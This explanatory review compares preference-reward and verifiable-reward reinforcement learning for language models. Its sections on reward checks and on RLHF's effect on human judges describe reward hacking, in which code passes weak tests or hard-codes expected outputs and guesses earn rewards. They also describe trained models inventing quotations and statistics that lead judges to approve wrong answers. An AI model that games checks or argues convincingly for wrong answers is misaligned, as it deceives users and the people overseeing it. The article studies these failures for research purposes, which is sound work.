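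That conclusion is partly right, but "wrong reasoning" includes answers that repeat the same few characters, only restate the problem, or break down into stray markup. A model that stops doing these things makes fewer "reasoning errors" even if its deductions are no better. Base models are prone to such failures. On Arena-Hard, 25.6 per cent of the base model's answers ran to the limit of 4,096 tokens, compared with 1.4 to 3.2 per cent after reinforcement learning.

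The programming scores are even more vulnerable to this problem. Qwen3-8B-Base often wrote out the code for a line break as text instead of starting a new line, which made its programs invalid. Correcting this raised its MBPP score from 9.8 to 43.1 per cent without any training. The 4B model's HumanEval score fell from 58.5 to 7.3 after one pass through the mathematics problems, but was 81.1 after five. The model is very unlikely to have lost its knowledge of Python and then regained it. Yin and colleagues attribute the early scores mostly to how quickly each run learned the response format, so some of the later gains in code probably have the same cause.

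The gains in mathematics depended on the kind of training. When Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the base model to imitate 5,000 chat conversations, its MATH-500 score fell to 46.2, and imitating 5,000 mathematics solutions lowered it to 65.8. Reinforcement learning instead makes the model favor some of its own answers over others, and with either reward this improved its mathematics. Whether it added ability or brought out what the base model already had is a separate question.

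Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong preference reward model may encode correctness. That is likely for this one, given how Liu and colleagues built it. Their annotators looked facts up and had a language model run code to see whether it worked. Language models then labeled far more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as a guide. On the mathematics pairs in JudgeBench, the reward model picked the correct answer 89.3 per cent of the time. Its rewards carry information that a hurried rater would not supply. Yin and colleagues therefore show that a reward model can do nearly as well as an answer key over a short run, but they don't show that ordinary human votes can.

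Two other results suggest that correctness information can't be the whole explanation. Yin and colleagues repeated the chat training with two smaller reward models from the same family, which are worse at recognising correct mathematics. They score 69.4 and 73.2 on that part of RewardBench 2, against 77.6 for the larger one. The policies trained with them reached 78.6 and 80.0 on MATH-500, compared with 79.2 originally. And training on only 1,000 chat requests, of which perhaps 40 or 50 concerned mathematics, was enough to raise the MATH-500 score to 76.4. If the policy had been learning mathematics from the reward model's scores, both the accuracy of those scores and the number of mathematics questions should have mattered more. It would be useful to repeat the training with the same prompts and settings, using a reward model fitted to quick, unaided human votes and another that gives random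 scores.

The other big limitation is that the runs were short. Each run sampled about 61,000 answers of at most 3,072 tokens, though the mathematics tests allowed 8,192. The models also did not use the long "thinking" mode that newer systems use. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI sampled about 5.3 million answers of up to 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose by 62 points. In the study by Yin and colleagues, RLVR on mathematics raised the 4B model's average over three AIME exams by 6.6 points. The near tie between the two rewards therefore covers only a small, early part of the improvement that RLVR can produce. DeepSeek-AI's reward-hacking example suggests that a preference reward would fall behind if training continued, but no one in these studies trained the same model for that long with each reward.

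### Using both rewards on one model

Developers who want a model to do well at both chat and mathematics must decide how to combine the two rewards. Yin and colleagues tried using them one after the other and also together, with half of the prompts for each.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH-500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with reward model only | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
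| Mathematics with check, then chat with reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat with reward model, then mathematics with check | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Both at once | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |

Starting with the answer check gave the best mathematics scores of any 4B run. But the two-stage runs had twice as much training as the others, and no run used two stages of RLVR for comparison, so the extra training could explain some of the lead.

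The chat results conflict. On AlpacaEval, the three combinations in the table scored well below chat training alone, but on Arena-Hard the two-stage runs scored slightly above it. In another run, Yin and colleagues followed chat training with checked web questions instead of mathematics problems. That model scored 60.4 on AlpacaEval, almost level with chat training alone, and 78.7 on Arena-Hard, slightly below it. The high AlpacaEval score for chat training alone may be partly luck, since it jumped from 45.1 to 61.2 over the last five passes through the prompts. Adding an answer check clearly didn't ruin the model for conversation, and adding a preference reward didn't make it worse at mathematics. The pipelines also differ in order. Tülu 3 trained on preferences before checks, while DeepSeek-R1 added preferences at the very end.

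### Why polish earns little from a check

The difference between the two rewards is easiest to see in GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek-AI used. For each question, the policy writes a group of answers, 16 in this case, and each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then computes how far each answer stands above or below the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

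Training raises the probability of answers whose advantage, $A_i$, is positive and lowers it where $A_i$ is negative. Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73, whether it is terse or elegant, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. When all 16 are wrong, the rewards are equal, so training reinforces none of the answers, however convincing some of them may be.

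A reward model nearly always gives different scores to different answers. If all 16 answers in a group are wrong, some will still score above the group's average, perhaps because they are tidier or sound more certain, and training will make answers like them more common. If all 16 are correct, training will favour those with the highest scores. Developers often want this second effect, since it can teach a model to explain its answers. It also helps explain why the largest gains in chat came with the reward model.

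Checkable rewards still influence style to some extent. The program has to find the final answer, so the policy must put it in the expected place. In the study by Yin and colleagues, the checker for web questions deducted half a point when it could find no final answer. Training also reinforces habits that tend to accompany correct answers, such as writing out intermediate steps, but it doesn't reward habits that don't help to reach the right answer. After RLVR, the 4B model's median answer length on AlpacaEval was about 435 tokens, down from 668 for the base model.

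### Passing a check without solving the problem

Checks can fail too, because they cover only the final answer or a program's behaviour on particular inputs, and a model in training tends to learn whatever earns the reward.

Weak tests are the main danger when rewarding code. Suppose a program meant to find the largest number in a list starts with zero and replaces it whenever it finds a larger number. The program works if the list contains a positive number, but wrongly returns zero if every number is negative. If no test includes an all-negative list, the program earns the full reward, and training makes the same mistake more likely. A model can also write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, if it has a way to learn them.

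Good tests are hard to get. DeepSeek-AI lacked the original tests for 7,655 problems from two competition sites, so it had a language model write programs that generate test inputs. It then discarded tests that known correct solutions failed, and from the rest selected tests that exposed known wrong solutions. This filtering is sensible, but it only guarantees that the tests catch the kinds of mistake found in those wrong solutions. A policy that produces millions of programs may make other kinds of mistake, which the tests could miss.

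In mathematics and science, the policy can reach the right answer by luck or through faulty steps, especially on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a policy makes 100 attempts at a question with four options, reasoning soundly in 20 and guessing blindly in the rest. The 20 sound attempts earn the reward, but so do about 20 of the guesses, so half of the rewarded answers contain no valid argument. If the question asks for a number instead and a blind guess is right 1 per cent of the time, lucky guesses make up only about 4 per cent of the rewarded answers.

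Even with four options, training favours sound reasoning on average, because sound reasoning earns the reward every time while guessing earns it one time in four. But when the policy can't solve a question at all, only lucky attempts earn the reward, and training teaches it the right letter for that question without improving its reasoning. About 22,000 of DeepSeek-AI's training questions were multiple choice, with four to eight options. DeepSeek-AI left out mathematical proofs because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct, so the training included no problems in which the reasoning itself is the answer.

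Models can also use multiple-choice options for shortcuts more sophisticated than guessing. Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from mathematics and engineering questions whose answers were expressions such as equations or matrices. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 69.1 to 62.9 per cent, and Qwen3-235B's fell from 69.3 to 55.6 per cent. In one example, Qwen3-235B had worked backwards from the options to find the one that fitted. Without them, it made false assumptions and got the question wrong. Some drop is natural because producing an answer is harder than recognising one. But a check on the chosen letter would have rewarded working backwards as much as deriving the answer. In their own training experiments, Aggarwal and colleagues got the best results when they excluded multiple-choice data.

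Answers that are complicated expressions are harder to check by rule, because a rule may mark two equal expressions as different. Aggarwal and colleagues used a large language model to compare each answer with the key, and found this crucial for training on such problems. Because such a checker is a learned model, a policy might in principle find wording that misleads it. Developers can limit this risk by giving the checker only the extracted final answer, without the surrounding prose, as Yin and colleagues did in their web runs.

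Flaws in a check are usually easier to repair than flaws in human judgement. Once developers know about the list of negative numbers, they can add a test for it and rescore every program with little effort. To fix a reward model that favours confident errors, they need new comparisons from people who can spot those errors.

Aggarwal and colleagues also tried to combine the strengths of both approaches. They used verifiable rewards to train a language model as a judge that reasons before comparing several answers, then trained a policy on its verdicts. They report that this worked better than a conventional reward model or a rule-based check, both on mathematics and physics problems and on instructions without an answer key. The judge still has to generalise from questions with known verdicts to questions without them, and its errors there are as hard to detect as a human rater's.

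## Does either method add reasoning ability or bring out what was there?

Yin and colleagues got most of their gain in mathematics from only 1,000 chat requests, so the base model probably already had much of the ability reflected in the higher scores. Long RLVR runs raise scores much further. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls it an open question whether these runs teach new skills or make existing ones more reliable.

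If RLVR mostly raises the odds of answers the base model could already produce, it differs from preference training only in degree. Both methods would then select among existing answers, and RLVR's automatic check would select the correct ones more reliably. If RLVR lets the model solve problems it couldn't solve before, it may do something that preference training does not.

In theory, both methods have the same limit. Under ideal training, an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a similar result for GRPO. In their equations, a policy that never answers a prompt correctly won't learn to do so, however long it trains on that prompt.

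But those equations treat each prompt separately. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one problem can make another easier. A language model also gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so the practical question is how many attempts it needs to produce a correct answer.

### What pass@k measures

Researchers study this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. They sample $n$ answers to a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate

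$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The bottom of the fraction is the number of ways to choose $k$ answers from the $n$ samples, and the top is the number of those choices that contain no correct answer. Averaged over many problems, the result estimates the share that a model can solve within $k$ attempts. The formula is unbiased, whereas the more obvious $1-(1-c/n)^k$ is too low on average.

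Suppose 2 of 32 answers are correct. Then pass@1 is 2/32, or 6.25 per cent, and pass@16 is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{30}{16}}{\binom{32}{16}} = 1 - \frac{16 \times 15}{32 \times 31} \approx 76\%$$

If training raises the number of correct answers to 16, pass@1 jumps to 50 per cent, while pass@16 rises from 76 per cent to nearly 100. The model could already solve the problem and now does so more often.

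The two measures can also move in opposite directions. For example, a model might get 2 of 32 answers right on each of two problems before training, then 24 right on one and none on the other afterwards. Average pass@1 would rise from 6.25 to 37.5 per cent, but average pass@16 would fall from 76 to 50 per cent.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with versions that other researchers had trained with RLVR. They tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems, from GSM8K to AIME 2024.

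The trained models did better when $k$ was small, but the base models overtook them on every test as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$. The same trend appeared in programming and in mathematics problems with images, although most of the models in those two areas had gone through instruction tuning before RLVR.

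They also found that one model's pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent during training, while its pass@256 steadily fell. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results, and the pass@1 of every trained model stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. RLVR was therefore still far from making the base model's occasional successes reliable.

A large $k$ gives a model many chances to reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read some of the solutions themselves. On GSM8K, they checked problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were five of six for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and four of six for the trained model. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain most of these successes,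 though the AIME sample is very small.

Yue and colleagues also argue that the base model already contains the trained model's lines of reasoning. They found that the base model assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability as the answers it was most likely to write itself. This evidence is weaker, because it comes from only two problems and averages over all the tokens in an answer. A solution may depend on one unusual step, which would barely change the average if the rest of the answer were long and predictable.

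Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect. A 7B Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every $k$, so the base model's score was not the limit for a network of that size.

One possible reason for the loss at large $k$ is that training makes a model commit to a single approach. In Rad and colleagues' equations, the correct solution that starts out most probable eventually displaces the other correct ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the loss on borderline problems, which the base model usually fails but sometimes solves. If the trained model settles on an approach that fails on such a problem, extra attempts no longer help.

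### Do the lost answers contain sound reasoning?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k counts correct answers even when the reasoning is faulty. They propose chain-of-thought pass@k (CoT-Pass@K), which uses the same formula but counts an answer only if both the result and the reasoning are correct.

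They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every value of K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam came out after the base model's training data ended. The difference was much less clear on two easier tests, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

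The researchers used a language model with 8 billion parameters to judge which reasoning was correct, running it several times on each solution, and reviewed some of the hardest cases by hand. The model was a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and might have been biased towards the fuller working that RLVR tends to produce. The results also conflict with the valid base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues found by hand. To settle the matter, people would need to grade a larger sample without knowing which model wrote each solution.

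Wen, Liu and colleagues also explain why a reward for the final answer can improve the reasoning. Let $p$ be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning gives a correct answer, and $\beta$ the chance that unsound reasoning does. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty.) The average GRPO advantages are then

$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

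where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the earlier example of a four-option question with 20 sound attempts and 80 blind guesses, $p$ is 0.2, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, so sound attempts get an average advantage of 1.22 and unsound ones −0.31.

This explains how sound reasoning becomes more common, but not how it first appears, because if $p$ is zero there are no sound attempts to reward. The theorem is therefore compatible with the view that RLVR brings out existing ability. Unsound reasoning can also survive for a long time. When the researchers repeated the DAPO training, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time after 180 steps, but a substantial share of those answers still contained flawed reasoning.

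### Harder problems and longer training

Some researchers report that RLVR can extend the range of problems a model solves if it trains on harder ones or for longer. According to Wen, Liu and colleagues, AceReason-Nemotron found gains in pass@k up to $k=1{,}024$, most clearly on recent programming problems. ProRL, a study of prolonged training, found new patterns of reasoning but also some loss of pass@k. It suggests that earlier runs may have covered too few subjects and stopped too soon.

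*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that a falling average can hide real gains. During training, the researchers tested the policy on problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The policy learned to solve some of them, including problems from a test not used in training. In another experiment, training only on the hardest problems, those with no success in eight attempts, raised pass@256 above the base model's, whereas training on easier problems could lower it.

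These results weaken the claim that RLVR inevitably narrows what a model can do. They don't show that the base model had no chance on the newly solved problems. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row. If training raises its success rate to one in 100, it has a 92 per cent chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts. The problem then looks newly solvable, although the base model could already solve it occasionally. Giving the base model another 256 attempts at the same problems would help, since it would solve some of them too.

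*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that partly reconciles the two views. A long solution succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success shrinks exponentially with its length. If each of 50 independent steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the whole solution succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the whole solution succeeds about once in 13. The model can then use steps it could already perform to solve a problem that it would almost certainly have failed in 1,024 attempts before.

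In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test, using random arithmetic expressions that could not have been in any model's training data. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on expressions with five or ten steps and rewarded answers for closeness to the true value. The trained model's average reward exceeded the best that the original model achieved in 16 attempts. Wu and colleagues think the model learned to apply its accurate single-step arithmetic to longer calculations. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did not pass the same mark. Sixteen attempts is also a much lower bar than the hundreds that Yue and colleagues allowed.

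Studies of a model's internal activity may eventually help separate new skills from better use of old ones. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RLVR changed which outputs a model favoured, but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. This finding fits the view that training brings out existing ability, at least in arithmetic. The finding is less informative about long proofs or programs, where the hard part may be combining familiar steps.

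### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried little or no information about correctness, and its MATH-500 score still rose sharply. This is the strongest reason to doubt that higher scores reflect new learning. The table gives the reported gains.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
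| Matching the true answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Using the required format | 13.8 |

The same treatment often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models. Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards strengthened Qwen's existing tendency to work through problems in code without running it. The share of answers that used code this way rose from 65 per cent to over 90 per cent, and for this model, such answers were more likely to be correct.

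Under GRPO, a policy trained on random rewards drifts towards what it already tends to write, even though such rewards should push it in no particular direction. This happens because GRPO limits how much each token's probability can change in one update. Wu and colleagues give an example with a limit of 20 per cent, where a token with a probability of 0.5 can move only between 0.4 and 0.6. The limit would let a token at 0.85 rise to 1.02, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so the upper limit never restrains that token. The limit therefore restrains increases only for less likely tokens.

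Wu and colleagues think Qwen was mostly recalling answers. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest of the problem exactly 54.6 per cent of the time and gave the correct answer 53.6 per cent of the time. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On LiveMathBench, whose problems were newer than the model, Qwen reproduced none of the problems and answered 2 per cent correctly. When they trained the model on randomly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement.

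Critics also question the size of the original gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including this one, with those in official releases or standardised tests. A Graphcore Research blog post on the paper gives the disputed starting score as 49.4 per cent, against 64.3 in other evaluations. Measured from 64.3, random rewards would have added about 6 points and correct rewards about 14. Wu and colleagues likewise found that Qwen's base model scored much better without the chat template, a fixed layout for prompts, and that much of the apparent gain came from adapting to the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later piece by the original researchers, describes a changed prompt that raised the score by 19.4 per cent over Qwen's default.

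Memory may not explain every gain from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) also reports such gains in Llama and QwQ models, and calculates that the limit on updates gives too weak a signal to produce them by itself. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle but not on its other tasks. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave models random rewards for responding to strings of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string. So the prompt may bring out useful behaviour, which even random updates can sometimes reinforce.

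A higher score for a Qwen base model does not by itself show that the model learned from the information in its rewards. This affects the near tie that Yin and colleagues found between answer checks and preference rewards, because they used mainly Qwen3 models, and PPO limits updates in the same way as GRPO. If much of the early gain would occur with almost any reward, two very different rewards will produce similar scores. Wu and colleagues report similar signs of memorisation in Qwen3. The one Llama model that Yin and colleagues trained gained little from either reward.

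Memorisation also affects the dispute over pass@k. A base model that has memorised some of the problems may recall their answers given enough attempts, which raises its score at large $k$. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in Llama, so memorisation is unlikely to explain all of it, but most of their models were Qwen.

Models differ even in how much reward error they tolerate during training. A survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), *Checking the Checkers*, describes an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent with correct rewards, while Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30 per cent were reversed. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including a run with uninformative rewards for comparison.

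### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The corresponding claim about preference training is older and broader. *LIMA* (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training teaches it which format to use with people, out of the many it already knows. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant.

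To test this, the researchers trained a base model to imitate 1,000 varied examples, all written in the style of a helpful assistant. According to an expert's summary in *OpenScholar* (2024), people found the resulting model's answers as good as GPT-4's, or better, in 43 per cent of comparisons. This showed how much a model can learn from a few examples, but the measure was human preference, which style can strongly affect. The model also learned by imitation, without preference training, so the result provides little evidence about whether preference training can improve mathematical reasoning.

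*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compared the RLHF-trained Llama 2 Chat with its base model token by token. The chat model answered a question, and at each point in the answer, the researchers gave the base model the text so far and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. The two models agreed at most positions, and many of the differences involved style, such as transitions and safety warnings.

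Two models can agree on most tokens and still differ in how well they reason. In the problem about the discounted coat, choosing "divide" instead of "multiply" changes one word and makes the answer right. The method also helps the base model at every position, because the base model is continuing text that the chat model wrote. Once the chat model has written that 80 dollars is 80 per cent of the old price, the base model may well continue correctly, even if it would rarely have written that sentence itself.

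*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) makes the related criticism that earlier studies had shown simple methods could achieve some of the effects of alignment, but had not shown what share of those effects was superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) adds that the hypothesis never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. Its supporters have also relied on different kinds of evidence. Some show that a model needs few examples, others that training needs to change only a few parameters, and others that a good prompt is enough. The paper proposes a stricter definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a result.

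In the study by Djuhera and colleagues, preference training nearly doubled a Llama model's MATH score, but whether that counts as added capability depends on the definition. If "capability" means how often a model is right on its first attempt, preference training added a good deal of it, which contradicts the hypothesis. If it means what a model can solve in many attempts, the gain could come entirely from problems the model already solved occasionally. Measuring pass@k before and after training, on new problems and with the reasoning graded too, would help show whether the model can now solve problems it couldn't before.

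## Does preference training make wrong answers more convincing to human judges?

Preference training may change how easily people spot a model's errors, even where it adds no ability. Testing this requires answers of known correctness from the same model before and after training, and judges who don't know which version wrote each answer. Wen and colleagues ran such a test and concluded that RLHF had made their models' wrong answers much more convincing. Researchers who later re-examined the result dispute its cause.

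### How the judges compared the models

Wen and colleagues used reading questions and programming problems. The reading questions came from QuALITY, a test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. From the four options for each question, the researchers kept only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick one and argue for it. Three to five people without a time limit had settled which answer was right. The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of difficult algorithmic exercises.

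The researchers first fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 on 531 answers with arguments and DeepSeek-Coder on about 2,100 correct programs. They then used PPO to produce three trained models, each with a different reward. For the reading questions, they used a "task-specific" reward model trained on people's ratings of arguments about QuALITY passages, and a "general" one trained on about 39,000 Chatbot Arena votes. The programming model was rewarded for writing programs that passed the two easiest unit tests. This reward involved no human preference labels, so the programming result bears as much on weak automatic checks as on preference training.

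The researchers hired 45 judges for the reading questions through the freelance site Upwork, gave each ten practice arguments, and dropped those who did badly or simply agreed with the model. The remaining 35 were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten of 20 student programmers passed a similar trial and then had ten minutes to judge each program.

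Judges rated their confidence that the model was right as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, and anything above 50 counted as approval. They earned $3 instead of $1.50 for a correct verdict on a reading question, and up to $9 for a correct verdict on a program. Nobody judged the same question twice. The table shows the before and after results in per cent.

| Training reward | Change in approval, in points | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
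|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The models' accuracy hardly changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the judges were wrong more than half the time, partly because "unsure" counted as disagreeing with the answer, which was an error when the answer was right.

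For each setting, the researchers sampled 200 questions, balanced between those both versions got right and those both got wrong. The false positive rates use only the questions both got wrong, so each rate is based on roughly 100 questions. At that sample size, even the smallest rise, 18.3 points in programming, is about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Error rates rose for 71 per cent of judges with the task-specific reward, 76 per cent with the general one and 90 per cent in programming, so a few gullible judges didn't produce the result either. But only ten programmers served as judges, and the test on their individual error rates barely reached significance (p = 0.049).

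### Where the extra approvals went

Approval depends on how often the model is right and on how judges treat its right and wrong answers. If $a$ is accuracy, $T$ the share of right answers that judges approve (the true positive rate) and $F$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{approval} = a\,T + (1-a)\,F$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a model's answers are right, and that judges approve 80 per cent of the right ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. Overall approval is 60 per cent. After training, accuracy is the same, but judges approve 68 per cent of the right answers and 64 per cent of the wrong ones. Overall approval rises by only six points, to 66 per cent, because a 12-point fall in approval of right answers partly offsets the 24-point rise for wrong ones.

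Wen and colleagues don't break approval down this way, but their figures allow an estimate. Judges make an error when they reject a right answer or approve a wrong one:

$$\text{error} = a\,(1-T) + (1-a)\,F$$

If accuracy stays the same, subtracting one equation from the other gives the change in $T$, and adding them gives the change in $F$:

$$\Delta T = \frac{\Delta\text{approval} - \Delta\text{error}}{2a}, \qquad \Delta F = \frac{\Delta\text{approval} + \Delta\text{error}}{2(1-a)}$$

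The starting models were correct on about 50 per cent of the reading questions and about 35 per cent of the programs. With those values, the equations give the following estimates.

| Training reward | Approval of right answers | Approval of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | −10 points | +22 points |
| Reading, general reward model | +2 points | +17 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | no change | +22 points |

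These estimates are rough, but small changes in accuracy would barely affect them. They differ from the published false positive rates partly because they cover all wrong answers, not just those to questions that both versions got wrong.

By these estimates, almost all the extra approval went to wrong answers, and judges became more doubtful of right answers when the models were trained with the task-specific reward. This helps rule out the harmless explanation that the models had become better at explaining their right answers.

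### How the wrong answers changed

Judges were at least as careful with the trained models' answers as with the original models'. Reading judges used their full three minutes for both versions. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. But after the models were trained, reading judges were more often 100 per cent confident that a wrong answer was right, and programmers were more often 75 per cent confident in a wrong program.

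Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the starting model's was often irrelevant or nonsensical. In some arguments, it defended one option at first and the other by the end. After training, the model defended the same answer throughout, and its fallacies were subtler. One question was about what would follow from redirecting money to open-access journals. The trained model backed the wrong option with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and a judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

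The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. This made their logic hard to follow, so judges relied more on running tests, which wrong programs often passed. In one case, both the starting model and the trained model wrote wrong programs. The trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote, so it looked better, but it passed only 26.8 per cent of the official tests, while the starting model's passed 58.3 per cent.

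The reward would produce roughly this result, because both the reward and the judges relied on a few easy tests. The trained model also made fewer obvious mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list. That is an improvement in itself, but judges had used those mistakes to spot bad programs quickly.

"Misleading" here describes the effect on the judge and doesn't imply that the model represented the answer as false and argued for it anyway. Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong answers with a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity as input. A similar method had detected flawed code almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. On their own models, the probe did little better than chance. These models may have no internal representation of their errors, or the probe may have failed to detect one.

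As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with true correctness as the reward, then had people judge the answers to 160 of the 250 questions in each dataset. Accuracy rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. The reading model's explanations, which were not rewarded, were generally unconvincing, and many judges chose "unsure". Programmers became more confident and better calibrated. So most of the effect seems to have come from the imperfect rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The dispute is about how realistic those imperfections were.

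### Stories that the models did not receive

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025) reported serious problems in the study's code. They had planned to build on the experiment and had reproduced its automatic part, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. Then they noticed that each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. The original researchers had not known that the starting model they released already chose B 88.5 per cent of the time.

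The code cut each story to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified 86 to 89 per cent of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to settle the answer. This standard is strict, because part of a story can make one answer more likely without proving it. Even so, a model given so little of the story may do best by picking a letter and writing a good argument for it. Always giving the same letter keeps accuracy near 50 per cent. The flat accuracy on the reading questions is therefore weak evidence that preference training cannot improve a model's reading.

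The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the model's answer with its argument, but none of the story, so they could not check a quotation or tell which option the story supported. They could only score how plausible the argument sounded. The human judges had the whole passage, so the reward models stood in for much less informed people.

The original paper's main text doesn't explain this, and Chandna and colleagues say the paper mentions neither the truncation nor the missing story. An appendix table does list the reward models' inputs without a passage. But it also omits the passage from the inputs of the model being trained, which did receive a shortened one, so readers could easily take the omission for shorthand.

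A reward model that is not given the story is close to the case in the earlier calculation where correctness has zero weight. Training then makes answers more polished without changing their accuracy, which is the pattern Wen and colleagues found.

The programming experiment had similar but milder problems. About 30 per cent of the problem descriptions were longer than 384 tokens and had their endings cut off. Programs were also limited to 384 tokens, which Chandna and colleagues suggest favoured dense code, which is harder for people to read. They did not retrain the programming model, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect there.

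The control experiment supports their caution. The only difference Wen and colleagues describe in that run is the reward, so it presumably had the same limits. Yet its programs misled judges far less often. The limits may have added to the effect, but the weak reward probably contributed more.

### What happened in the corrected run

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent as the reward rose. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52 to about 50 per cent.

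Some of the gain may come from a change in format. The corrected model had to write its reasoning before its answer, and early in training it sometimes ran out of space before reaching the answer. Its accuracy during training started at 36 per cent, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so some early responses probably contained no usable answer. But learning to finish an answer can't by itself raise accuracy above 50 per cent on two-option questions, so much of the gain must come from choosing the correct option more often.

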